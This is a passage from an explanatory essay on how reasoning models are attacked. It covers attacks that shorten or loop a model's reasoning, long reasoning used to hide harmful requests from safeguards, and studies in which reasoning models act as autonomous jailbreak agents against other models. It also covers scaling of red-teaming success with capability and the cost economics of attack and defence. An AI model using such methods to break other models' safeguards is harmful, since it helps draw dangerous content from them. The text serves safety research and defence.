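Other attacks interfere with the model's reasoning. One made the model reason less, and was much more effective on o1-mini than on o1-preview. Developers can watch for unusually short reasoning, but very long reasoning can also be a bad sign. At every level of computing power except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in a typical case. The model seemed to get stuck in unproductive loops, and Zaremba and colleagues warn that an attacker could cause this deliberately.

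Later in 2025, researchers found an attack that uses long reasoning to hide a harmful request from the model's safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that it worked more than 80% of the time in some tests, including on major commercial models.

The effect of longer reasoning also depends on who can read it. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that small open models became more robust when they reasoned for longer, as OpenAI's models had. But if the attacker could see the intermediate steps, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. This makes sense if a failure anywhere in the visible text counts. The publisher's chatbot might name the murderer in its notes while deciding to leave the name out of its answer. If each step of the notes had an independent 1% chance of revealing the name, ten steps would reveal it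 about 10% of the time and 100 steps about 63% of the time.

### Stronger models as attackers

Attackers can use reasoning models too. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) told four reasoning models to jailbreak nine other models through conversation. The attacking models had only written instructions, with no special training or search software, and planned each ten-turn conversation themselves. They tried to get the other models to comply with 70 harmful requests, and three language models scored the replies for harm from 0 to 5. *Nature Communications* published the study in 2026.

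The study's overall attack success rate of 97.14% means that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced a reply with the highest harm score. Single replies reached that score much less often, from 2.3% of replies on drugs to 7.9% on cybercrime. Still, the conversations made a difference. When the researchers put the requests to the targets directly, even the most compliant model gave a reply with the highest score to only about 4% of them.

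Success depended heavily on the attacker. DeepSeek-R1 got a top-scoring reply from at least one target for 90% of the requests, while Qwen3 235B did so for 12.9%. Qwen3 often revealed its plan to the target, or dropped its role and started trying to prevent the jailbreak. Success varied even more by target. At least one attacker succeeded on 90% of requests against DeepSeek-V3, 61% against GPT-4o and 2.9% against Claude 4 Sonnet. Using a reasoning model as the attacker therefore didn't guarantee success against a well-defended target, at least with these models from 2024 and 2025.

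Hagendorff and colleagues warn of an "alignment regression", in which each new generation of models makes it easier to break the safeguards of earlier ones. They didn't test attackers without reasoning ability, so the experiment can't show how much the reasoning contributed. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence because it compares more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets with a wide range of abilities. More capable models were better attackers, but their success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

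If an attack's success depends on the difference in capability between the attacker and the target, general progress in AI doesn't automatically favour either side. A more capable new model is harder for existing models to attack. But a model that stays in use for years faces better attackers every year, which is a particular problem for models whose weights anyone can download.

An attacker can also make up for a lack of general ability with specialised training. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, a survey first released in 2024 and since updated, describes attacking models trained by reinforcement learning to produce a chosen behaviour in a target. According to the survey, even attacking models with one billion parameters can jailbreak much larger models. An outsider may therefore not need a training run as large as GPT-Red's.

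### One defence, many attacks

Howe and colleagues count the compute needed to attack a single input, but they count the developer's compute for the whole training run. Counting the compute needed to attack 100 inputs instead would move the line on the graph up without changing its slope. But it would make a large difference to which side uses more compute, because a developer trains the model once and every user benefits.

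Suppose again that the slope is 0.5, an invented figure, and that a developer has spent $1 million on adversarial training and a successful attack costs $10. Spending another $1 million raises the cost of an attack to about $14.14. This is a bad bargain for the developer if there is only one attack, but if attackers have to pay the extra $4.14 every time, their total extra spending exceeds the developer's after about 241,000 attacks.

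The developer can deter attackers without outspending them, by making an attack cost more than they expect to gain. A cost of $14.14 would deter someone who expects to gain $12, but not someone who expects to gain $1,000. A slope below 1 therefore matters most when a single success is very valuable to the attacker, as it might be with weapons or a company's secrets.

The developer pays for longer reasoning on every request. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, the developer pays for 10,000 longer replies to make one attack harder. Some of that money isn't wasted, since longer reasoning also improves ordinary answers. Zaremba and colleagues suggest using more reasoning when the stakes are high.

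Attackers can spread their costs too. Someone who trains an attacking model can use it on many targets, and someone who finds a universal jailbreak can publish it for others to use at almost no cost. In the example above, the developer's second million would then have cost the attackers only $4.14 in total. Howe and colleagues' experiments don't cover this case, because they searched for a new suffix for every email, while the suffixes that Zou and colleagues found in 2023 worked on many requests and several models. Once an attack is public, the cost per use depends less on how hard the attack was to find than on how soon the developer blocks it.
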